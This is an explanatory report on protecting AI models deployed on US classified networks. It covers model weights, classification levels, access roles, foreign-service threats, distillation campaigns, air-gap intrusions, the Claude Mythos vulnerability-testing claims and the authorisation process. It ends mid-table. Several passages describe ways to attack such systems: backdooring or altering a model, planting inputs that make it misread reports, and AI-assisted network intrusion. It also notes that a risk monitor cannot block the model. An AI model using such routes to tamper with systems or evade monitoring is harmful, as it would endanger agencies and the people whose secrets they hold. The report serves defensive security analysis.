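# Protecting AI models in classified government networks from foreign intelligence services and insiders

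## What does it mean to run an AI model on a classified network?

A classified network is a government computer network approved to carry information up to a stated level of secrecy and kept apart from the internet. Over the past two years, US defence and intelligence agencies have put commercial AI models on such networks. Most are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and staff use them to sort intelligence, plan operations and work through classified documents. Each installation puts the model, a company's most valuable file, on the same network as government secrets, often on machines that another company runs. Foreign intelligence services have reasons to want both the model and the secrets, and some of the people with authorised access could hand them over.

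### What a model consists of

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a fairly small program that does arithmetic with them. The developer (the company that builds the model, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic) sets the weights by training. The program guesses the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, compares the guess with the real continuation, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. After enough rounds the numbers hold whatever the model can do. Training a leading model is a vast industrial undertaking, but copying the result takes only a file transfer. A model of one trillion weights, at one byte per weight, fills one terabyte, and a pocket-sized drive can hold that. (The trillion is an illustration: most leading US developers do not publish the number.)

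Running the finished model is called inference. A person or a program supplies text, called the prompt, which the software splits into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. The model uses its weights and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer, or output, is complete. The weights must be available to the chips throughout, in a form the chips can use. Inference does not change the weights, so a model that has just summarised a secret report holds no trace of it in them, although the surrounding software may keep a full copy in its logs.

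Weights change only when someone trains the model further. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on chosen examples, which adapts a finished model to a particular job. Government users often need this because developers train public models to decline certain requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic already offered security agencies separate custom models, which its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes as refusing less often when the material is classified and better at handling languages and dialects of intelligence interest. An agency could also fine-tune a model on classified documents, in which case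 the weights may contain secrets.

### Levels, compartments and networks

The US government classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do. Disclosure could cause damage to national security if the information is Confidential, serious damage if it is Secret, and exceptionally grave damage if it is Top Secret. Access requires a clearance at the right level, but a clearance alone is not enough. Some information is held in compartments, open only to people the government has specifically admitted, whatever their clearance. For all other classified information, readers must need it for an official task, a rule known as need-to-know. For example, a Top Secret clearance does not entitle a shipping analyst to read a file on a human source in another region.

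Staff may handle compartmented intelligence only inside a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building the government has accredited for the purpose, and they leave their phones outside.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the War Department, keeps separate networks for different classification levels. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic and connects to the internet, SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret material. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped, meaning that no network connection joins them to the outside. The term can mislead, because both networks span many sites with a large population of users and administrators, and because data still crosses the gap. Staff deliberately bring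 in software, updates and new models, either on physical media or through a cross-domain solution, a controlled device or service that moves data between networks of different classification.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the security requirements for the department's clouds and sorts them by "impact level". DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) lists four levels. Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control. Levels 4 and 5 are for unclassified information that does need special control, with Level 5 the stricter. Impact Level 6, or IL6, is for classified information up to Secret. Only clouds reserved for the department or for federal agencies can qualify for IL6, and they either stand alone or connect to Secret networks.

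Officials and companies also talk of "IL7", but DISA's guide has no such level. The guide excludes missions above Secret, which fall under other department policies. An earlier edition had a section headed "Beyond Level 6", for clouds holding information above Secret. DISA removed it in March 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016). The label remains in use, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", which seems about right. An outsider can look up much of what IL6 requires of a cloud, but DISA's public guide lists no requirements for IL7.

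### One question, from desk to model and back

Suppose an analyst at a military headquarters wants to know whether fuel deliveries to a foreign naval base have changed over the past month. This example is at the Secret level because DISA's guide doesn't cover higher classifications.

She logs on to a SIPRNet terminal with a smart card that holds her cryptographic identity. DISA requires this for cloud systems on that network unless a review board approves an alternative. She uses the model through an application built by an integrator, a contractor that connects a model to an agency's data and workflows. For Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, the integrator is Palantir.

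The application searches the reports her account is allowed to open and retrieves, say, forty. It then assembles the prompt from the integrator's standing instructions, her question and the text of the reports, so the model receives many pages of Secret material even though she typed only one line.

That prompt travels over the classified network to a server in a classified cloud, where the weights are already loaded. For the few seconds that inference takes, the server holds both the weights and the forty reports in a form its chips can compute on. Even strong encryption of the stored files doesn't protect the weights or the reports during that time.

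The answer comes back to the application, which displays it and normally logs the exchange. With Claude Gov, a monitor also records a risk score for each prompt. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the monitor cannot block or change anything the model does.

The model's answer also needs a classification, possibly a higher one than any of its inputs. Garrett Lee, who runs public-sector security sales at Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A model has access to maintenance schedules, supply records, readiness data and deployment plans, each properly protected, and a user asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The model produces an assessment of military weakness that was in none of the documents. Lee's firm sells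 security products, so he has an interest in raising this concern, but intelligence services knew about the problem of aggregation long before language models made it quick to combine information this way.

### Who can touch which part

At least four parties take part in that exchange: the developer, the cloud operator, the integrator and the agency. The table shows a typical division of responsibilities, assembled from DISA's rules and the court record. The exact division varies by contract.

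| Part | Who supplies or owns it | Who can reach it in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer | Administrators of the machines that hold them; in Anthropic's case, not the developer |
| Servers, storage, physical network | Cloud operator, or the agency in its own data centre | The operator's or the agency's administrators |
| Application and standing instructions | Integrator | The integrator's engineers and the agency's administrators |
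| Reports, questions, answers, logs | Agency | Cleared users, plus administrators of any layer where the text is readable |
| Encryption keys for stored data | Agency | The agency alone, under DISA's rule |

Who administers the machine that holds the weights depends on what the agency has bought. If it rents bare infrastructure, the cloud company secures the servers and storage, and the agency secures the operating systems and applications it runs on them. If it buys a finished software service, the cloud company secures everything from the physical network up to the application. In a data centre under the department's own control, the agency is responsible for everything, including the hardware. For Levels 4 to 6, DISA requires administrators to be US citizens, US nationals or "U.S. persons", a legal category that also includes permanent residents.

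DISA wants the agency to have exclusive control of the encryption keys to its stored data, partly to limit what the cloud company's own staff can access. But this rule covers the department's data, and a developer's model weights may not count as that. The protection of stored weights presumably depends on terms agreed between the developer, the operator and the agency, and outsiders see little of those terms.

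People who use Claude or ChatGPT over the internet send their prompts to machines that the developer controls, directly or through a cloud partner. The developer can watch for misuse, replace the model or switch it off. Anthropic can do none of this on a classified network. In April 2026 it told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility, no technical ability to intervene and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This statement served Anthropic's interest in the case, because the government was then arguing that the company had backdoor access. By August the government had backed away from that argument, and Judge Lin treated the lack of access as undisputed. She also found that Anthropic's usage policy is purely contractual. The company cannot enforce it by technical means and has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses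 the model.

Her findings concern one company's models, and other developers may have negotiated something different. The arrangement may also change. In a memorandum of 27 October 2026, Emil Michael, an under secretary and the Pentagon's technology chief, ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud firms get onto classified networks. The study's technical questions include mechanisms for vendors to reach customer data on those networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. Any such mechanism would add people to the right-hand column of the table.

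### Three things to protect

The first asset is the weights. Whoever copies them can run the model on their own machines, without paying and without any monitoring the developer has built. The second is the classified data in the prompts, retrieved documents, outputs and logs. The third is the model's integrity, meaning that the model in operation is the one the agency tested and that nobody has altered its behaviour. An attacker could break integrity by changing the weights, rewriting the integrator's standing instructions, or planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates.

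The developer cares most about the weights, because it sells access to them and cannot recall or disable a stolen copy. A leaked intelligence report may embarrass the developer, but the secret in it belongs to someone else.

The order is different for the agency. A leak of its data can expose sources and operations, and a tampered model can mislead the people who choose targets. Theft of the weights harms the agency less directly, particularly when the developer sells a closely related model to the public. The government's conduct fits this ranking. DISA's rule on keys protects the department's data. When the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, its stated fear was that it could not trust the company "to ensure the integrity of its models", not that a third party would steal the weights.

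The agency still has reasons to protect the weights. A foreign service with its own copy could experiment until it found inputs that make the model misread a report, then plant those inputs where an analyst's application would pick them up. If the agency has fine-tuned the model on classified documents, the weights are also secret. But the company with the most to lose from a theft cannot monitor the machines that hold the weights, so that job falls to people who have other things to protect first.

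### Which models are on which networks

Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude was part of mission workflows on classified networks through Palantir, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Defense Department had used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quotes a person familiar with the product as saying that it could operate in top secret environments. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters, reported that no other company's chatbot was available on classified networks as late as February 2026. Anthropic made the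 same claim in its lawsuit that March, but qualified it with "reportedly".

The monopoly ended in a contract dispute. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, and at the end of February the department ordered a six-month phase-out of its products. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to bring other companies' AI onto IL6 and "IL7" networks. It named seven companies that morning and added Oracle within hours, so reports from that day differ on the number. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some develop models and others mainly supply infrastructure. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, and the department did not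 say when any model would be available.

By 10 September, Michael had told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" away from Anthropic on classified systems, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This was a spoken estimate, and he did not say whether he meant 90% of systems, users or queries, which could be very different. On 5 October the department said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products entirely. However, several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Their account fits poorly with Michael's figure, and the public evidence does not settle which is closer to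 the truth.

The exit may well be slow. Joe Saunders, who heads the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Military Times that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. Instead of relying on Claude, the department's policy is now to have several models from several companies. Michael argues that this makes the department more resilient, since a department with one supplier is stuck if that supplier falls behind or withdraws. The policy also means that classified networks hold more sets of weights, and that staff from more firms help put them there.

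GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform for everyday work, is unclassified, though news coverage can easily confuse it with the classified networks. It opened in December 2025, and Google's Gemini was on it early. ChatGPT joined on 31 August 2026 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Grok arrived with it, in a rollout meant for some 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). When the War Department reported in May that 1.3 million people had used its AI, it was counting GenAI.mil users, and it gave no figure for the classified networks. A company's presence on GenAI.mil does not mean its model is on SIPRNet or JWICS. OpenAI said in February that classified work would need a separate agreement.

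Allied governments have mostly started with cloud or data platforms and added AI models later. Australia's government announced in July 2024 that Amazon Web Services would build a top secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies, at a cost of at least A$2 billion. NATO's Communications and Information Agency bought a version of Maven for the alliance's operational command in March 2025, and in November it announced an order for an air-gapped edition of Google's cloud for NATO's analysis and training centre in Poland. Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud in September 2025. France chose a domestic AI developer, and in January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, whose models are to run on infrastructure under French control. The public record of who can access what is fuller for the United States,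 largely because a lawsuit forced disclosure.

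## Which foreign services target these models, and what have they achieved?

No public report describes a foreign intelligence service stealing, reading or altering an AI model on a classified network. There is better public documentation of what foreign services and companies have done to similar targets. In 2008 a worm from a foreign intelligence agency spread through US military networks, according to the Pentagon. Three US agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale, and contractors with clearances keep reporting approaches from abroad. How relevant these cases are to classified AI depends on what an intruder wants.

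### Four aims

A foreign service that wants to steal a commercial model's weights could target the developer's copy or the one on the classified network. It will go after whichever is easier to reach, which is probably the developer's, because the developer has to serve customers over the internet. The classified copy becomes the better target when it differs from the commercial one, for example because an agency has fine-tuned it on secret documents.

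A service that wants to read classified data has fewer targets to choose from, because the prompts, retrieved reports and logs exist only on government networks. It also needs much less material. A month of questions from one headquarters might fit in a single small file, and even without the answers, the questions would show what the commanders there were worried about.

To corrupt a model, an intruder has to get altered weights, instructions or documents into the system but doesn't have to get anything out. Nothing has to come out for disruption either. A foreign service plants hidden access in peacetime and uses it in a crisis to shut the system down or degrade it. According to the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment, cited by the US research organisation RAND (2024), several foreign agencies can already penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. A military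 staff that relies on a model to sort intelligence would feel its loss most in the first days of a conflict.

### How much effort a state can spend

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry about how attackers might steal weights. It then sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind a single operation. A newer RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same definitions.

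| Category | Staff | Budget | Time | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | Hobbyists, and hackers who try many targets at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Up to $1 million | Several months | Major criminal groups and industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but real access |
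| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The categories classify operations rather than countries, so the same service could run an OC4 operation against a contractor while saving its OC5 effort for something else. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so operators of a classified AI system should expect such attacks routinely. OC5 operations are rare, but a country's most capable military AI might justify one.

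The staff in the two highest categories include hackers, recruiters of human sources, and people trained for physical break-ins. They also have help that money alone doesn't buy, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The budgets understate a state's resources because they cover only the specific operation. A service that has spent years building tools and access can reuse them against the next target at little extra cost.

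RAND gives some rough indications of the scale of national cyber operations. Former FBI director Christopher Wray implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million on cyber operations. US agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a *Washington Post* report that RAND cites. None of these figures measures how much effort any service devotes to AI.

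The scale has two weaknesses when applied to classified networks. RAND's experts broadly agreed about what attackers up to OC3 could do but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, the categories that matter most there. The scale also puts insiders in OC3, but a foreign service that recruits an administrator has the insider's access as well as its own staff and money. RAND acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification.

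### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. US prosecutors have pursued AI company staff over stolen trade secrets, but those cases concerned other technical material. The public accusations US agencies made in 2026 concern copying a model's behaviour, which does not require its weights.

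RAND did, however, count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed another leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both models leaked after the developer had given copies to outsiders, as developers also do when they supply a government, and neither leak required a foreign service to break into the developer.

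The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before being discovered, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders would find it even harder to learn of a theft from a classified network, because the agency would probably classify the incident and a developer in Anthropic's position cannot see the machines.

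A foreign service would also have little reason to reveal a model it had stolen. If a company released a stolen model, researchers might recognise it, but an agency could use one privately for years. All this is reason to doubt the clean record, but it does not show that a secret theft has taken place.

RAND also lists organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security, including several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. These cases are better evidence of the general risk of a breach than of the risk to AI weights, which are unusually large files and may be easier to monitor than a few pages of documents.

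### Copying a model by questioning it

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory about what NSA called "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese companies. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, they said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, across millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

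Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers send the teacher many prompts, save its answers, and train the student until it gives similar answers to the same prompts. The student ends up with different weights but some of the teacher's behaviour. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the technique is well established and often legitimate. The objection is to how the companies got the answers. Just Security describes fraudulent accounts and deliberate evasion of the developers' defences in campaigns that came to light in February 2026. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the September advisory alleges something similar, with requests spread over different accounts and platforms.

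A distilled model is usually less useful than stolen weights, which give the thief the original model with all its abilities. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in a memo that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The distilled model may still be much weaker than the original on tasks that its makers didn't cover in their queries.

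The six accused are companies, not intelligence services. According to Just Security, the national security argument is that the capabilities could pass from such companies to the Chinese military and intelligence services, because Chinese policy deliberately links civilian and military technology.

Distillation requires querying the model, which outsiders cannot do on a classified network. A foreign company can open public chatbot accounts under false names, but to query a model on SIPRNet it would need a cleared person with a smart card and a terminal on that network. A recruited user could submit some queries, but millions from one account should stand out in the logs if someone checks them. Removing the answers would be easier than collecting them, because a billion tokens of English text takes up roughly four gigabytes, far less than the terabyte that a large model's weights might fill.

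Keeping a model on a classified network protects only what is unique to the classified version. If the developer sells a closely related model to the public, a foreign company can distil that one without access to a government network. The distilled model would lack the effects of any fine-tuning on classified documents, and the company would not see the agency's prompts and reports.

### Approaches to people with access

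A foreign service that cannot open an account can look for someone who has one, or try to get its own candidate hired. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees security at US contractors with clearances and collects their reports of suspected foreign approaches. DCSA (2026) found that sending résumés to these contractors was the most common method, at 28% of reported collection attempts. Email was the most common channel, at 32%, and the two shares overlap because people can send résumés by email.

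The agency counts attempts, successful or not, but only those that contractors noticed and reported. Firms find a suspicious job application far more easily than a hidden program on a server, so the figures probably overstate the share of crude approaches. The figures also cover the whole cleared defence industry, with no separate count for AI.

Even so, applying for a job makes sense as a way into a classified AI system. The cloud operator and the integrator both employ administrators, some of whom can access the weights or the data. An applicant rejected by one company can apply to another.

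The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat to the techniques behind AI models, which an employee can explain in conversation. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, so an insider who wants those has to move a very large file. Classified reports are more like techniques, because a user can read one and remember the important part.

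### Two air gaps that intruders crossed

In 2008 someone inserted an infected USB drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Two years later William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that a foreign intelligence agency had put the malicious code on the drive. The code copied itself to a network run by US Central Command and spread through classified and unclassified systems. Lynn did not name the country, though press reports pointed to Russia.

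The worm, which researchers call Agent.btz, exploited a Windows feature that could run a program automatically when someone connected a drive. An infected computer copied the worm to other drives that staff plugged in, and those drives infected more computers. Anyone who used the same drive on an unclassified machine and a classified one could unknowingly carry the worm from one to the other.

Getting information back out was harder, because the worm tried to contact an internet server for instructions, and computers on an isolated network could not reach it. Stolen files would have had to leave on a drive too, and public accounts don't establish that any classified data reached the attackers. The Pentagon still banned removable drives for a time, and the clean-up took more than a year.

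Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, shows what intruders can do when they don't need to get data out. It was designed to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, where the control systems had no internet connection. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility. The attackers first infected several Iranian companies, apparently expecting staff or contractors to carry the worm into the plant on a drive or laptop. It exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about, one of which let the worm run as soon as a user viewed the contents of an infected drive.

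Once inside, Stuxnet searched for a particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers and left other equipment alone. When it found the right one, it changed the speed of the centrifuges and showed the operators normal readings recorded earlier. The attackers did not need a live connection because they had written the whole plan into the code. RAND lists the Iranian nuclear programme among well-defended targets that suffered severe breaches.

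An attack to corrupt a classified AI model may be easier to prepare than Stuxnet, which required detailed knowledge of one plant, because a foreign service can practise on the model's public version. The service still needs to know how the agency has set up its own system, and an attack that works on the public version may fail after fine-tuning.

Both cases are old, and the Pentagon tightened its rules on removable media after the first. They don't show how often foreign services get into SIPRNet or JWICS today, but they do show that staff can carry an attack across an air gap during ordinary work. They also show that corrupting or disrupting a system is easier in one respect than stealing from it, because the attack only has to cross the gap once.

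### Did Claude Mythos break into classified systems?

RAND's categories are based on the assumption that difficult attacks need many skilled people and a lot of time. AI models that can find and exploit software flaws may reduce the need for both. The most alarming public claim concerns Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations because it can attack software.

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release.

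*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives a narrower account from an unnamed US official. The official said that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, and that it identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

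Finding a vulnerability is very different from breaking in. A vulnerability is a mistake that might let an attacker in. To break in, the attacker has to turn it into working access, often by combining several flaws and getting past other defences. The official's account confirms a test and some quick discoveries, but it does not confirm any break-in, let alone entry to almost every system.

No agency has publicly confirmed Warner's claim or disclosed which systems Mythos tested, as International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* pointed out. "Our classified systems" could mean the NSA's own, the military's or the whole government's. The testers' starting point is also not public. If they gave Mythos an account inside the network, the test did not show that it could get past an air gap.

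Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later wrote that taking the remark literally would be a mistake. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out the caveats. By then people on social media had turned the quotation into a story about an AI hacking the NSA. Straight Arrow found that the quotation described an internal test, in which the agency reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks.

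More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives said in a letter, covered in the same Associated Press report, that Anthropic's Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They wanted the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But if they are right, a foreign service does not need to steal Mythos to attack this way, because it can use other models, including some that anyone can download.

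This evidence makes it quite plausible that Mythos found serious flaws in classified systems faster than human testers would have. Warner's stronger claim is based on his memory of a private conversation, and the only official who has described the test did not support it.

### What controlled tests add

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are mock networks built for practising attacks. In one range, the attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that a preview version of Mythos had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

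The range was easier than a real network because it had no defenders trying to stop the model, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The result is from April, and developers have since released stronger models.

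If models keep improving at this work, an attacker with the staff of an OC3 operation could attempt attacks that used to require OC4 capabilities. This would most help services that have money and motive but few expert hackers. The leading services already have the experts, so they would mainly work faster and handle more targets.

An air gap limits how directly they can use that advantage, because a model on a server in Beijing or Moscow cannot guide an intruder's program step by step without a connection to it. The attackers could use AI to prepare code in advance, as Stuxnet's makers did by hand, or smuggle in a small model with the code. They might also try to manipulate the model already on the network. A person would still have to bribe an administrator or carry a drive into a SCIF, although AI could help write a convincing message to a potential recruit.

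Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, which was the purpose of testing Mythos on government systems. The benefit depends on how quickly they fix the flaws the models find. On an isolated network, staff have to transfer each update across the air gap and check it, so a flaw may stay open longer than on an ordinary company network.

### The NSA's warning on encryption

SIPRNet and JWICS connect distant sites, so their traffic travels over lines that a foreign service might tap. Encryption makes the intercepted traffic unreadable. A service that broke the encryption could read classified prompts and answers without entering a server room or recruiting anyone.

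On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption. Leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current methods, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The NSA wants agencies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by both future quantum computers and ordinary ones. It advised them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

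The public does not know which methods are affected or how badly. Anthropic published a theoretical finding about attacks on post-quantum encryption in the same week, but a US official told the *Journal* that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. The NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) likewise said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly.

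Upgrading encryption is urgent because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The danger is greater for classified data than for model weights, because a model may be obsolete within a few years, while a report that identifies a human source could endanger that person for decades. Better encryption will protect future traffic, but not traffic that a foreign service has already recorded.

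## How is an AI system approved to handle classified information?

A new AI model goes through the same approval process for classified systems as a change of encryption, even when an agency wants to make that change quickly, as the NSA urged. A named authorizing official reviews the evidence about a system and then signs an authorization to operate (ATO), which formally accepts the risk of running it. Defense Department policy forbids a system to start operating without an ATO. Separate procedures cover the building that holds the machines and the people who run them.

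### From categorising to monitoring

Approval follows the Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal computer systems. The Defense Department's version, Instruction 8510.01 (DoD, 2022), assigns responsibilities and sets procedures. After preparation, such as deciding who owns the system and where its boundary lies, the framework has six steps.

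The owner first categorises the system by judging how much harm would follow if someone read its information, altered it or made it unavailable. A national security system gets separate ratings of low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The application that answered the analyst's question about fuel deliveries would probably rate high for confidentiality, because the reports are Secret, and for integrity, because commanders may act on the answers. It might rate only moderate for availability if staff could still read the reports themselves.

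A rating can also become outdated, because a model's answers may be more sensitive than the documents they are based on. DoD (2025), a guide to applying the framework to AI, recommends that owners examine the system's outputs and reconsider its rating no later than when the authorisation is due for renewal.

The ratings determine a starting list of controls, which are required safeguards such as scanning for vulnerabilities or recording what administrators do. The owner adjusts the list to suit the system and explains each change in a security plan. Engineers then implement the controls, though some are usually already in place. For example, if the cloud operator guards the building and encrypts the disks, the application inherits those protections. This saves a lot of repeated work, but a failure in the cloud's controls affects every application that relies on them.

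Next, assessors read configurations, run scanners, question administrators and sometimes attack the system. Weaknesses the team has not fixed go on a "plan of action and milestones", with dates for dealing with them. The authorising official receives all this and can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse.

Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. DoD's guide calls for regular scans and a review of the controls at least once a year. Under a July 2026 Pentagon memo, the department's security monitoring teams have at most 72 hours to triage an incident and 24 hours to report it to Cyber Command (reported in Edwards, 2026, *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements*).

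### What the official accepts

The person who signs accepts the system's remaining risk but does not certify that the system is secure. According to slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2023), the department grades a programme manager on cost, schedule and performance, and every compromise among these leaves some risk. Someone else must accept that risk before the system goes into use.

The authorising official works for the same part of the department that wants the system and has to weigh the risk against the mission, so the official may knowingly approve a system with a serious flaw. If a scan finds a problem rated high or critical and the team can't fix it before deployment, DoD's guide says the official can either refuse approval or grant it with a written justification.

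Under the same guide, authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although they should consider the performance figures. An approved model may therefore interpret reports from a naval base poorly. The testers have to find out how well it performs, and the commander has to decide whether to rely on it.

An authorization to operate (ATO) usually lasts three years, according to Carnegie Mellon University, and is granted on the assumption that the system's security won't change significantly in that time. That assumption is less likely to hold for a language model than for a payroll database, because the model's developer may release several versions in a year.

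### Which rule book applies where

Agencies choose their controls from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue with more than a thousand entries. Many of the rules for classified systems cover which entries to choose. For national security systems, which include any system that handles classified information, agencies follow *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), or CNSSI 1253, issued by the interagency Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). It sets minimum standards, which agencies can add to. Since October 2023, the Defense Department has required these standards for all its systems, including those that are not national security systems.

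An AI system that runs on a commercial cloud needs another approval, which starts with DISA assessing the cloud. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for AI developers, lists the reference frameworks for IL6 as CNSSI 1253 and FedRAMP High, the strictest set of controls for civilian government clouds. If the cloud passes, DISA grants it a provisional authorisation, which lets agencies use the cloud but does not approve what they put in it. The agency's own official relies on DISA's work for the lower layers and separately authorises the system that includes the application and the model.

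Other authorities apply to compartmented intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503 makes the head of each intelligence agency responsible for accepting the risk of that agency's systems, and ICD 705 governs the accreditation of SCIFs. Thiergart and colleagues summarise the ICD 705 standards as covering the perimeter, intruder alarms, entry control, soundproofing and protection against stray electromagnetic signals that could reveal data to an eavesdropper. A server that holds only Secret information doesn't need a SCIF, but it does need an approved secure room.

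| Rule book | What it governs | Who decides | Edition or latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
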